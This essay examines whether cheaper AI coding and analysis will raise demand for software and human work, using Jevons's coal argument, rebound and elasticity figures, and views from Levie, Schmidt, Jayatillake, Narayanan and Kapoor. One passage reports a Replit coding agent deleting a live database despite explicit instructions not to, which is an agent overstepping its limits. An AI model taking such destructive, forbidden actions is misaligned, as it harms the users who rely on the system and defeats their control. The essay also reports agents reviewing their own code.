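# Does cheaper AI work increase the demand for software and analysis?

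## Jevons's argument and what it means for software and analysis

Custom software and data analysis have long been expensive because skilled people made them largely by hand, and most organisations bought far less of either than they could have used. For example, the manager of an imaginary wholesaler with forty employees wants a small program that matches delivery notes to invoices, and wants to know which customers are slowly taking their orders elsewhere. A contractor would charge $20,000 for the program. The customer question would take an analyst a week, and the firm has no analyst. So the clerks keep matching invoices by hand, and nobody looks into the customers. With current AI systems, the manager can have a working draft of the program in an afternoon and a first answer about the customers the same day. The firm pays a small usage fee, and someone spends a few hours explaining the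 job and checking the result.

If AI makes software and analysis cheaper, firms might do the same work as before and keep the saving. Or they might buy software and analysis they used to go without, perhaps so much that they spend more than before. People who expect the second outcome tend to call it the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who made a similar argument about coal in 1865. His argument was narrower than most modern uses of the phrase.

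### What Jevons argued about coal

William Stanley Jevons wrote *The Coal Question* for a country whose industry ran on cheap coal. He feared that ever deeper mines would make coal expensive, as he explained in the preface to the second edition, but he did not expect the mines to run empty. Many people at the time took comfort in the idea that engineers would learn to get more work out of each ton, so that the country would need less coal, but Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas".

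Jevons reasoned that the coal a trade burns equals the number of works times the average tons each one burns. Better engineering cuts the tons per works, but it also changes the number of works. If a blast furnace needs less coal for the same yield of iron, profits rise and new capital comes into the trade. The price of pig iron falls, buyers want more of it, and owners build more furnaces, until the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better engineering saves. Jevons pointed to Scotland, where the coal needed per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its old level while the total coal burned in making iron had grown ten-fold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirty-fold. The writer whom Jevons quotes on the iron trade credits the cheaper process with that growth only "in some part".

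Jevons found a second kind of case in the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine lost so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so, as Jevons put it, the engine consumed no coal because its rate of consumption was too high. Later engineers raised the work done per bushel of coal at least ten-fold in under a century, and steam engines went on to drain mines and drive factories. Economists now call this latent demand, meaning that people would pay for something at a lower cost but do not pursue it at today's cost. Demand for the wholesaler's invoice program is latent in the same sense.

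Jevons excluded household fires from his argument, since families could cut down if they chose and most of the coal they saved would stay saved. Although the mechanism he described has lasted, his forecast was only partly right. Coal use did keep rising, but new mining techniques averted the shortage, as Newport notes in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) reports that John Maynard Keynes judged the argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated" in 1936.

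### Rebound

More than a century later, energy economists turned the mechanism into something they could try to measure. They call it rebound: the part of an efficiency saving that extra demand uses up. In the form that Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, gives it:

rebound (%) = (1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving) × 100

Suppose engineers expect a new boiler to cut a factory's fuel use by 20 per cent, but fuel use falls by only 15 per cent. The factory loses a quarter of the expected saving, so rebound is 25 per cent. At 100 per cent, the factory saves no fuel. Above 100 per cent, it burns more fuel than it did with the old boiler. Only this last case is a Jevons effect, which energy economists also call "backfire".

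Some of the extra demand is direct, as when the owner of an efficient car drives further, and some is indirect, as when the same driver spends the petrol savings on a flight. The direct part is easier to study. For household heating and driving in rich countries, Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville (2009) concluded in *Empirical estimates of the direct rebound effect* that it should generally offset less than 30 per cent of the expected energy savings. People there use somewhat more heat and travel somewhat more, but still burn less fuel.

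Estimates for whole economies are much higher and much less settled. Santetti puts rebound in the United States close to 100 per cent within about three years of an efficiency gain, but the earlier US estimates he surveys range from 13 to 104 per cent. So wide a range suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the method used. Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, described the paradox as "extremely difficult to test empirically".

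Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, judged that an efficiency improvement is more likely to cause a net increase in energy use when it comes early in the life of a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or the electric motor, and when producers adopt it. Loft insulation is unlikely to cause such an increase. AI looks more like the steam engine than loft insulation, which is a reason to take the analogy seriously, but the resemblance doesn't measure AI's effect on demand.

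### Price elasticity and the threshold of one

Whether cheaper production raises or lowers total spending depends mainly on how strongly buyers respond to price. The price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. OpenStax's *5.3 Elasticity and Pricing*, a textbook chapter, includes sample elasticities of 0.20 for electricity and 1.44 for computers, so a one per cent price cut would raise the quantity sold by 0.20 per cent for electricity and 1.44 per cent for computers.

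Suppose a firm buys 100 analyst reports a year at $1,000 each, and the price halves. For a change that large, the percentages compound, so the new quantity is the old quantity × (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity.

| Elasticity | Reports bought at $500 | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $50,000 |
| 0.5 | about 141 | about $71,000 |
| 1 | 200 | $100,000 |
| 1.5 | about 283 | about $141,000 |

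The firm buys more reports in every row except the first, where demand does not respond to price. Its spending rises above the original $100,000 only in the last row. If quantity is proportional to P^(−ε), where P is the price and ε is the elasticity, then spending is proportional to P^(1−ε), so a lower price raises spending only when ε is greater than one.

The same threshold applies to the resource used to produce the reports. Suppose each report used to take 20 hours of an analyst's time and now takes 10, and that this time is the whole cost. At an elasticity of 0.5, the firm's use of analyst time falls from 2,000 hours a year to about 1,410. At 1.5, it rises to about 2,830, which is a Jevons effect. For small improvements in this simple case, the percentage rebound is the elasticity times 100.

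For Jevons's argument to hold in practice, the seller has to pass the saving on as a lower price, and the resource that became cheaper has to be a large part of what the buyer pays. Buyers also usually respond more over years than over months. Whether demand for computing is elastic enough to pass the threshold of one is unsettled, because the studies of cloud services that *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) brings together have elasticities from about 0.5 to 1.2.

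### What is getting cheaper

"AI labour" here covers two kinds of system. Assistants answer one request at a time, such as completing a line of code or drafting a database query, and a person decides on each next step. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Given a description of a bug, an agent can read the code, plan a fix, edit the files, run the tests and try again if they fail. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes the move from assistants to agents as a change in the division of labour, in which engineers delegate whole tasks and then steer and check the work.

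Software here includes both a twenty-line script that one clerk uses and a product with a million customers. Analysis can be a single query ("how many orders came in late last month?"), a written report, a lawyer's review of a contract for unusual clauses, or a sales forecast.

Companies that sell AI models usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Tunguz (2026), in *There's not enough AI*, listed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the end of July 2026. At that rate, a 3,000-token memo costs nine cents to write. Agents cost much more because they read files, call other programs and go back over their own output. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that teams of agents working in parallel use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session.

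The token bill is also only part of the full cost of getting a usable result. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* adds 45 to 90 minutes to write the specification of a medium-sized feature, about four minutes of a senior developer's time to check each AI suggestion, and the hours spent repairing faults found later. In a parallel case from energy research, Sorrell and colleagues recount a field trial in which 98 participants received washing machines that used 48 per cent less energy per wash. The amount of clothing they washed rose by only 5.6 per cent. Time made up 80 to 90 per cent of the cost of doing laundry, so even a large cut in the energy bill hardly changed the total cost. If specifying and checking come to dominate the cost of software in the same way, a further fall in token prices will have little effect on demand.

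A pilot tests whether a system works before anyone depends on it. For example, the wholesaler runs the new program on last month's invoices and compares the results with the clerks' own. In production, the system is used regularly for real work, and the clerks no longer match invoices themselves. AI has made pilots very cheap, but getting to production involves many of the costs that aren't in the token bill.

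### Three claims under one name

Jevons's paradox was that making iron with less coal per ton increased total coal use, because cheaper iron led people to buy more of it. In the analogy with AI, software and analysis correspond to iron. Coal could correspond to either the AI computing that each task uses or the working hours of programmers and analysts. As a result, people who apply the paradox to AI often merge three separate claims, which concern the amount of software and analysis produced, the amount of computing used, and the number of hours worked.

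One claim is that organisations will make more software and analysis. This requires only that demand respond to price, so it is the easiest of the three to believe. Schieferdecker expects lower costs to make tools worthwhile for individual or temporary needs, but leaves open the empirical question of whether total demand will grow disproportionately. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, makes a conditional version of the claim for automated checking ("Jev" is a commercial AI model that its makers named after Jevons). A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions could check all of them. Hill lists reasons this might not happen: the firm may have little latent demand, the extra checks may be worth little, or the cost of reviewing and integrating the results may exceed the saving. Hill also distinguishes more checking from more judgement about what to do.

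Another claim is that organisations will use more AI, or spend more on it. A firm can use more AI and still spend less, since five times the tokens at a tenth of the price would halve its bill. Higher output doesn't guarantee a rise in either use or spending. If the number of reports doubles while the AI cost of each falls to a quarter, the bill halves. AI use can also rise without any extra output. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that as tokens get cheaper, users will want deeper reasoning on each task. In one multi-agent system for software development that Schieferdecker cites, repeated review of the code used 59.4 per cent of all tokens. Some growth in AI use is also substitution, with machines taking over tasks that people did before.

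The claim that matters most to workers is that there will be more human work. Jevons made this claim in passing when he discussed seamstresses, who he thought had often gained from the sewing machine because cheaper sewing increased the demand for sewing. In *Jevons paradox*, an early application of the idea to programmers, Willison (2024) raised the possibility that cheaper code could lead to much more custom software and therefore to more demand for software engineers. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reports a similar prediction from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. *The Jevons Misunderstanding*, a newsletter essay, objects to the weak step in this argument, which is the move from growing demand to the conclusion that workers will be fine.

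*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) gives two conditions for cheaper AI work to increase demand for human work: buyers must respond strongly to lower prices, and human skill must remain a necessary complement to what the machine does. Coal met the second condition because a more efficient furnace still burned coal, but a more capable AI agent may not need an analyst. Suppose a firm goes from 100 reports a year at 20 hours of human work each to 300 reports at 5 hours each. It pays for far more AI, but its need for human work falls from 2,000 hours to 1,500.

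## The case that lower costs unlock projects nobody could afford

People who expect AI to raise demand usually begin with the work that nobody does today. In July 2024 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote two short posts about the future of software engineering. In *Jevons paradox*, he suggested that demand for engineers could rise, but only as "one possibility". He reasoned that each engineer would produce more value, which would make hiring one easier to justify. He was more confident in the other post, because he thought there had been "way more demand than supply for custom software" almost since the invention of computers. He compared AI to YouTube and TikTok, which led to many new kinds of video without putting professional film crews out of work.

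Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, extended the idea from code to office work in general in his essay *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, published on 26 December 2025. The marketing trade site PPC Land retells the essay's history of computing, in which manufacturers sold mainframes in the hundreds, minicomputers in the tens of thousands and early personal computers in the millions. In the 1970s only a very large company could afford good accounting software, but by the 2000s any barbershop could rent it over the internet. These changes lowered the cost of work with fixed rules, such as adding up accounts. Levie argues that AI agents now do the same for work without fixed rules, such as reviewing a contract, researching a market or writing a program.

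Levie argues that managers thinking about return on investment focus too much on the return, when AI's main effect is to shrink the investment. A small team has to choose between a better web page, a new product feature and faster answers to customers, because each takes time from the others. If each costs very little, the team can do all three, and it can try ideas before knowing whether they will earn a return. Willison (2025) quotes Levie's prediction that most future tokens will go to things "we don't even do today as workers". Levie's examples include software projects nobody would have started and contracts nobody would have reviewed.

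That prediction is about the use of AI, and it could come true even if total spending on software fell. Levie's history has a similar gap, because he counts computers rather than the money spent on them. A hundred-fold rise in the number of computers raises spending on them only if the average price falls by less than a factor of a hundred. Levie also expects demand to grow ten-fold or a hundred-fold in many areas of work, but he doesn't derive those figures from anything.

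Levie also told the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) that engineers have clustered in technology companies because software projects cost too much to justify anywhere else. If agents make an engineer two to ten times as productive, he argued, marketing, legal and accounting departments can start to justify their own projects, and demand for engineers will spread across the economy. O'Reilly agreed with the argument but warned that the evidence on software jobs was more mixed than the hiring figures that had prompted the conversation.

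Levie has a commercial interest in this argument. Box manages documents for about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 and sells AI tools for working with them. In The Star's *How 1 tech company created 13 new types of jobs* (2026), Levie explains that selling AI to customers is one reason Box needs to hire. GitLab, which sells a platform for software developers, made much the same argument in May 2026, in an announcement that also included job cuts. Willison shares GitLab's hope but points out that a company whose business depends on growth in software engineering has a strong incentive to believe in that growth. Either company's confidence is therefore weak evidence for the argument, which has to be judged on its premises.

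### What the argument assumes

Four things have to be true:

1. Organisations have many possible projects that are worth something to them, but less than the projects cost today.
2. AI lowers the full cost of a project, and not only the cost of writing the code.
3. Organisations notice that more projects have become worthwhile, and start them.
4. The extra projects need people.

Levie needs the last assumption because he also argues that AI won't shrink the number of jobs. A prediction of more software and analysis alone doesn't require it.

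Suppose an insurer has ten possible projects, worth $150,000, $120,000, $90,000, $70,000, $50,000, $40,000, $30,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $5,000 to it. Each project costs the same, and the insurer carries out every project worth more than it costs.

| Full cost of each project | Projects worth doing | Total spending | Total value of those projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2 | $200,000 | $270,000 |
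| $60,000 | 4 | $240,000 | $430,000 |
| $20,000 | 7 | $140,000 | $550,000 |

When the cost of a project falls from $100,000 to $20,000, the number of projects the insurer funds rises from two to seven. The insurer is much better off, since the value of its projects minus their cost rises from $70,000 to $410,000. But its spending falls from $200,000 to $140,000. Spending would have risen only if more than ten projects were worth over $20,000.

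The middle row shows that a smaller fall in cost can raise spending more than a larger one. When the cost falls from $100,000 to $60,000, the insurer's price elasticity of demand is about 1.4, so it spends more. From $60,000 to $20,000 the elasticity is about 0.5, so it spends less, because it has already started its best projects and few are left. Whether spending rises depends on how many projects are worth slightly less than they currently cost, and Levie's historical examples don't show how many there are in software today.

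The five newly affordable projects are also worth less, averaging $56,000 each, compared with $135,000 for the first two. Small-scale software shows signs of a similar pattern. *AI is driving a boom in modestly successful software projects* (Goedecke, 2026) compares installation counts from about twenty plugin directories, app stores and similar sites before and after coding agents became common. In the directory for one screen reader, slightly more than twice as many new add-ons passed a thousand downloads, but the number passing ten thousand did not rise. Most of these add-ons are hobby projects, so they are only loosely comparable to an insurer's projects.

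Levie's best reply is that the list is too short. The managers wrote it when a project cost $100,000, and at that price nobody bothers to propose something worth $25,000. Four more projects of that size would bring the insurer's spending to $220,000. The software engineer Addy Osmani makes the same point about office work as a whole in *The Efficiency Paradox*, a response to Levie. He writes that companies may find they have been "massively under-investing" in it because so much worthwhile work cost too much.

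### Who would do the extra buying

The insurer is an existing buyer that does more work. According to the technology publication Every, Levie thinks most companies are already in this position, and do less work than would be profitable because time and labour are scarce.

New buyers could matter more for total spending. Four small firms that each have one project worth $30,000 would buy nothing at a cost of $100,000. At $20,000 all four would buy, spending $80,000 in total. With the insurer's $140,000, that makes $220,000, which is more than the insurer used to spend alone. Levie's own example is a services firm with ten employees and no custom software. Building and maintaining an app might have taken several people, so the firm never began. Now one employee can build a prototype in a few days and find out whether it is useful. If there are many firms like this, total spending can rise even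 if every large company cuts its software budget.

Lower costs can also lead to uses that nobody anticipated. Willison quotes an online commenter's example of electronic displays. Modern screens need far less power than the old cathode-ray tubes, and fast-food restaurants now use rows of them for menus that used to be printed on paper. Bus stops have screens for timetables that change twice a year. The commenter believes that displays now use more power in total than ever. For software, the equivalent might be a program that someone writes for one meeting and then deletes. Nobody can survey the demand for such things in advance, so this part of the argument is the hardest to check.

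Fortune (2026) questions whether cheaper legal memos and financial models will meet previously unmet demand, or whether most of that demand has already been served and fewer people will do the same work.

### Unmet demand before AI

Some evidence of dormant demand predates AI and comes from people with no AI to sell. From the 1980s, researchers wrote about the "applications backlog", the systems that employees had asked for and the computing department had not yet built. Alloway and Quillard (1983), in *User Managers' Systems Needs*, surveyed more than five hundred managers who used computer systems and found "overwhelming" demand for new ones.

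Boogaard and Spoor (1994), in *The Software Crisis in the Netherlands*, collected several high estimates of the queue from earlier writers, including three to four years of work in most organisations and four years at a US Air Force software office. Some of those writers also described a hidden backlog of requests that employees never made because the visible queue was so long, which is close to Levie's point about the missing projects.

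Boogaard and Spoor then tested these claims with a survey. They sent questionnaires to 485 computing managers at Dutch organisations with more than 500 employees, and 98 replied. About 65 per cent called the backlog a moderate or big problem. But of the 77 who estimated how long it delayed projects on average, about two-thirds said six months or less, and only four said more than a year. Backlog size and project delay are different measures, since a department can have years of requests on file and still start its favourite projects within months. Even so, the Dutch results give reason to doubt the more dramatic claims.

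A backlog is also an imperfect measure of latent demand. Some projects in the queue were worth more than they cost and were waiting for an available programmer. Others may have been worth very little and requested only because the computing department didn't charge for its work. Several of the Dutch managers thought the backlog was a matter of setting priorities. These surveys are decent evidence that large organisations wanted more software than they got, but they don't show how much more those organisations would have bought at a fifth of the price. They also leave out small firms, where Levie expects much of the new demand.

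In the Dutch survey, about four in five managers agreed that higher productivity had not reduced the work of maintaining software, because systems had become more complex and interconnected. This looks a lot like rebound, since the time that better tools saved seems to have gone into more ambitious systems.

Boogaard and Spoor also describe an earlier fall in costs that fits Levie's history well. As computers became cheaper in the 1950s and 1960s, smaller organisations could consider buying one, and applications with modest benefits became worth their cost. Demand for programmers grew so fast that employers ran short of them. However, a cheaper computer still needed someone to program it, whereas an AI agent does some of the programming itself.

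### From a cheap draft to a finished project

AI has lowered the cost of writing code. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, report that the lowest cost of solving at least 60 per cent of the tasks in one coding benchmark fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 by August 2025. For an organisation that builds its own software, though, they also count the costs of checking the program, moving over from the old system, hosting, maintenance and expected failures. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) similarly concludes that AI cuts the cost of building a system substantially but the cost of running it only moderately, and that the owner takes on new expenses for AI usage, quality checks, oversight of AI-written code and integration with existing systems.

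Suppose that $60,000 of the insurer's $100,000 project goes on writing code and $40,000 on everything else. If AI cuts only the coding cost by 90 per cent, the project costs $46,000 rather than $10,000. Five projects are then worth doing, for a total of $230,000. The non-coding costs rule out two smaller projects that would have gone ahead at $20,000, but they also raise the insurer's total spending above its old level. Reducing those costs would therefore lead to more software but might reduce spending on it.

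Levie himself doesn't expect the change to be quick. He told O'Reilly that companies keep their information in dozens of systems that agents can't easily search, and he predicts that fixing this will take a decade. Someone also has to notice that a task could be done differently. In *AI, tools and transformation*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) observes that big American companies already own hundreds or thousands of pieces of software and are still full of boring, repetitive tasks. He thinks most people don't naturally look for ways to build a tool. Some critics also doubt that firms have enough good ideas. Rutt's *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers* gives the example of a small manufacturer with fifty employees and no custom software. Cheaper code would solve only part of its problem, because nobody there can specify what a program should do or fix it when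 it breaks.

Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from the spring of 2026 in which 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had turned down at least one software product or extra feature because coding agents let its own staff make the equivalent. Much of this may be substitution, since a firm that builds a screen recorder instead of renting one has not acquired a new kind of software. A survey of developers points more towards new demand. Of 13,338 respondents who build software in-house, 77.3 per cent make small scripts and 63.0 per cent make internal tools for their team, while only 18.6 per cent said they were replacing paid vendors. But developers wrote plenty of small scripts before AI too, so the survey doesn't show how many of these projects the old cost would have ruled out.

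The assumption that the extra projects need people is the one most likely to go out of date. Levie argued for it in December 2025, saying that agents need management, oversight and a lot of context, and that customers will expect more from the finished work as agents improve. He also pointed to marketing, where better technology made advertising affordable for small businesses and the number of American marketing jobs grew more than five-fold in fifty years, though PPC Land notes that an AI system produced the estimates behind that comparison. Meanwhile, according to Malo and colleagues, the benchmark tasks that leading agents complete half the time have doubled in length about every 129 days since 2023, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For a model released in April 2026, that length was about 17 hours. If agents also learn to specify, check and maintain what they build,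 the ten-person firm will find its first custom program easier to justify but will have less reason to hire an engineer to look after it.

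## Two opposing views: machines do the extra work, or people remain the limit

Few of Levie's critics doubt that cheaper code will lead to more software, but they disagree about how much human work it will need. Some expect AI agents, often directed by people who have never written a program, to do nearly all of it, so that software jobs disappear even as the amount of software multiplies. Others think people still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, and that AI has sped up only the steps in between. If they are right, the amount of software will grow more slowly than the fall in coding costs suggests, and it will still need engineers.

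### More software, fewer developers

In Jevons's day, each new steam engine needed people to tend it, so employment grew along with the use of coal. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, accepts that cheaper software will bring in new buyers, as cheaper steam power did, but thinks these buyers can do without the people who used to tend the engine. Schmidt, who coaches chief technology officers, gives three reasons:

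1. Companies are short of good ideas for software, and extra developers would not supply them.
2. AI raises each developer's output faster than the demand for developers grows.
3. Much of the new software will come from people such as restaurant owners, coaches and teachers, who never employed developers and won't start now.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If companies have few good ideas, they will add little software when code gets cheaper, and most of the growth has to come from outside them. The backlogs that computing managers described in the 1980s and 1990s also suggest that companies had more ideas than their programmers could build. Similarly, Bennison (2026) recalls in *What's the Purpose of PRs in the Age of AI?* that ideas were plentiful, but a company had only enough developers to build one or two of them.

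In a more recent case, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and their agents merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026. A chart in Willison (2026), *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic (2026) calls the latent demand for merging code "practically infinite", because each time its engineers removed a bottleneck, the amount of code went up again. But Anthropic sells coding agents, few firms resemble it, and a count of code changes can't show how many were worth making.

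Schmidt's point looks stronger as a forecast than as history, because a shortage of good ideas matters little while programmers are scarcer but could matter a great deal once they no longer are. In *AI and the 'skinny hamburger, fat bun' problem* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Yahoo Finance product chief George Leimer says teams there used to think hard about what to build because engineers' time was scarce. Now, he says, they can build almost anything at once, and they risk building things nobody needs.

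Schmidt supports his second reason by citing a freelancer he knows who runs six projects at once. Suppose the freelancer used to run one at a time and now finishes six in the same period. Clients would have to want six times as many projects to keep the same number of freelancers busy. That would be hard to achieve, but one person's workload is very weak evidence about a whole profession, and someone would also have to maintain the six finished systems.

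Schmidt is an example of the third reason. He has built a newsletter tool, a program for managing his coaching clients and several utilities for his blog, all for his own use. Some of these replaced paid subscriptions, so homemade software can also take customers away from the companies that employ developers.

### The Jevons inversion

David Jayatillake developed the same idea around New Year 2026 in *Jevons Inversion*. He argues that the usual version of the paradox assumes the same people keep doing the work, whereas coding agents mostly remove the need for the specialist. Anyone competent with Excel already understands data and conditional logic, so even if they can't write a program by hand, they can describe one to an agent, see whether it works and ask for changes. He imagines an office worker who needs to convert some data once, gets a script from an agent in seven minutes, saves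 two hours of tedious work and never opens the script again.

Cheaper code is only part of Jayatillake's explanation for why this software is so cheap. A commercial product has to serve thousands of users, protect many organisations' data, and come with documentation and support, while a program on one person's laptop needs almost none of that. He therefore expects millions of people to make small programs that no engineering department would have found time for. He expects less work for application developers who build similar products at one company after another, but thinks engineers who build databases, compilers and security-critical systems will still be needed.

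This claim is about who does the work, so the total human time spent on software could still rise, spread across people with other job titles. A stronger version is that agents will meet the new demand with hardly any human effort. Jayatillake comes close to this when he suggests that an agent with a memory will produce each similar script faster than the last, until writing a program and using one are hard to tell apart. In that case, the amount of software could grow enormously without adding much work for anybody.

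Both versions depend on the programs staying small and private. The wholesaler's invoice program is harmless while one clerk uses it to double-check paperwork. Once the firm relies on it to pay suppliers, a mistake costs money, and somebody has to fix the program when a supplier changes its delivery notes. In *The system around the code*, Siddiqi (2026) describes how Jason Lemkin of SaaStr spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with an agent on Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted a live database although Lemkin had told it in capital letters to leave it alone. Siddiqi blames the failure to keep the system under development separate from the one that people depend on, which is ordinary engineering practice. In *Coding is NOT solved*, the engineer Alex Ewerlöf (2026) counts personal software among the few cases in which nobody needs to read the code, and argues that owning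 anything more serious requires a person to understand it.

### Who looks after it all

Those who expect demand to expand can answer Schmidt and Jayatillake that somebody must maintain and secure whatever gets built. Rutt points out that software creates demand for more software. A company that builds a customer database soon wants reports, backups, a mobile version and a log for the regulator, whereas burning coal in a factory did not make the accounting office need more coal. He expects faster production to leave people with more systems to supervise and more generated code to understand. Researchers whose work The Decoder described in April 2026 similarly argue that engineering discipline becomes more necessary as experts in other fields build their own systems.

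Schmidt concedes part of this. He quotes the software writer Mike Grouchy's warning about "more software than our organizations can safely operate, secure, and maintain", and advises chief technology officers to keep a small core of specialists so that homemade software doesn't ruin the company. The disagreement is over how large that core has to be. Rutt's reply shows that software will need upkeep, but not that firms will pay people to do it. A firm can leave an old program unpatched for years, as many already do, or have an AI agent patch it.

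Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about office work, hopes the Jevons paradox holds for AI because he prefers it to a shrinking job market, but he warns that a sudden rise in demand can have ugly side effects. Efficient steam engines, for example, covered buildings in soot. Email and chat made messages much easier to send, so people sent far more, and Newport says the average knowledge worker now faces an interruption every two minutes.

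Something similar has happened to Apache DataFusion, a free database tool that volunteers maintain. Outsiders contribute by opening a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews before merging. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that open requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened twelve in under three hours. Lamb, one of the reviewers, thinks most of the new requests came from short prompts to coding agents, and that the people who submitted them had barely looked at them. A lot of the AI-written code he sees works but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has.

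Cheaper code created more human work here, but much of that work was reading proposals that took their senders almost no effort. Lamb found it demotivating enough to question the future of open-source software. A rise in hours worked is therefore not always welcome, even to people who want the expansion argument to be true.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI leaves work like reviewing to people. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) divides software work into three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what the software should do and planning it. Executing means designing and writing it. Delivering means testing it, connecting it to other systems, maintaining it and being accountable for it. Engineers move back and forth between these kinds of work rather than doing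 them in sequence.

For the wholesaler, deciding includes choosing what the program should do when only half an order arrives. Execution is writing the code that matches the documents to one another. Delivery includes testing the program on real invoices, connecting it to the accounts, and responding when the firm pays somebody twice. All of this needs a person who understands both the business and the program, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat that understanding as a separate bottleneck.

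They argue that coding agents have almost eliminated the work in the middle layer and left the outer two largely unchanged. In their view, coding was never most of the job. The studies they cite put it at 9 to 61 per cent of a developer's time, and Narayanan said in a July 2026 talk, reported by Lichtenberg, that execution was only ever about a third. He added that the outer layers are "arguably expanding", because easier building makes it easy to start projects and harder to keep up with choosing and checking them. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes a similar finding from Annie Vella's research on 158 professional engineers. Their effort had moved from creating software towards what Vella calls supervisory engineering work, which means directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it.

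The argument about jobs depends heavily on the size of the middle layer. If execution takes a third of the human hours in a project and AI reduces that to zero, the project still needs two-thirds of its original hours. The number of projects then has to grow by only half for total hours to recover. On the most generous reading of Schmidt's freelancer, the number of projects would have to grow six-fold.

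### Why the outer layers might resist better models

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI hasn't reached the outer layers yet, and they believe that better models alone will not automate them. They give a separate argument for each layer.

Deciding what to build means weighing users' needs, market demand, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. Models will take over some of these decisions. But once an AI system can make a decision, a firm's competitors can use AI to make it just as well, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no point at which these run out, because software keeps getting more complex.

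On delivery, they note that AI is still unreliable, so a team that released critical software without testing and understanding it would risk its own survival. Even if AI became reliable, they say, societies could still choose to hold people accountable through professional norms, liability law and regulation, many of which already exist. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but has to keep the machine under control.

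Neither argument fully supports the conclusion. The argument about deciding explains where a firm's advantage will come from but little about how many hours people will work, since a company might need only a handful of people for its hardest choices. The first step of the argument about delivery depends on what models can't do today, so better models could make it false. The second step describes a choice societies could make, but a firm whose rivals have dropped human checks will be under pressure to drop them too. The crane comparison can also support the opposing view, because one operator lifts what used to take a whole gang of labourers.

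### Cautious optimism about engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor use the three layers to make their own version of the expansion argument. In effect, they think software meets the two conditions that Steele and Cruz set: buyers will want much more of it as it gets cheaper, and AI is a poor replacement for engineers (in economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between them is low). They think the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI are consistent with this argument, because most had other causes.

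They compare the history of software with that of farming. Machines made farm work far more productive, but people can eat only so much, so farms ended up needing few workers. Demand for software has not reached a similar limit. They estimate that the amount of software has grown a millionfold, while the number of programmers in the United States has grown from almost none in 1950 to millions. This history is good evidence that people can find uses for a great deal of software but, like the programmer shortages of the 1950s and 1960s, it is weaker evidence about jobs once agents can also write programs.

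They consider growth in the number of engineers likely but not certain, and warn that individual careers could be unstable even if total demand is strong.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Jayatillake confuses one layer of the job with the whole. They distinguish "vibe coding", in which the user tells an agent what to make and never looks at the code, from "agentic engineering", in which an engineer supervises the agent and is responsible for what it produces. When the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL appeared, people also hoped that ordinary users would soon write their own software, but each time this didn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think most people lack the judgement to make good decisions and stand behind them, and that learning the syntax was never the real barrier.

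This is persuasive for software that many people rely on, but much less so for the office worker's seven-minute script, where the stakes are low and the user can quickly see whether it worked. People also had to learn earlier programming languages, while an agent takes instructions in plain English. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the dispute may turn out to be semantic. They and Jayatillake expect people to spend more time getting computers to do new things, and disagree mainly about whether those people will be today's engineers.

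### Agents in review and delivery

In *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), Laurie Voss accepts that demand for software has no practical limit but rejects the idea that delivery will remain human work. Voss sees no structural reason why agents can't learn to review, maintain, release and scale up software, and expects them to take over review and maintenance first. In two years, the share of real bugs that leading models could fix on the main benchmark rose from roughly 50 to 95 per cent, though on harder tests the best models fix about 59 per cent. Voss thinks the most durable parts of the job are deciding what to build and deciding what counts as good. If so, only the top layer of Narayanan and Kapoor's account would remain close to its present form.

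By late 2026 AI agents were doing some code review. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes how PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers. Meta automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. In the same month Anthropic released a trial version of a set of code-review agents (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47 per cent of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure may be too high.

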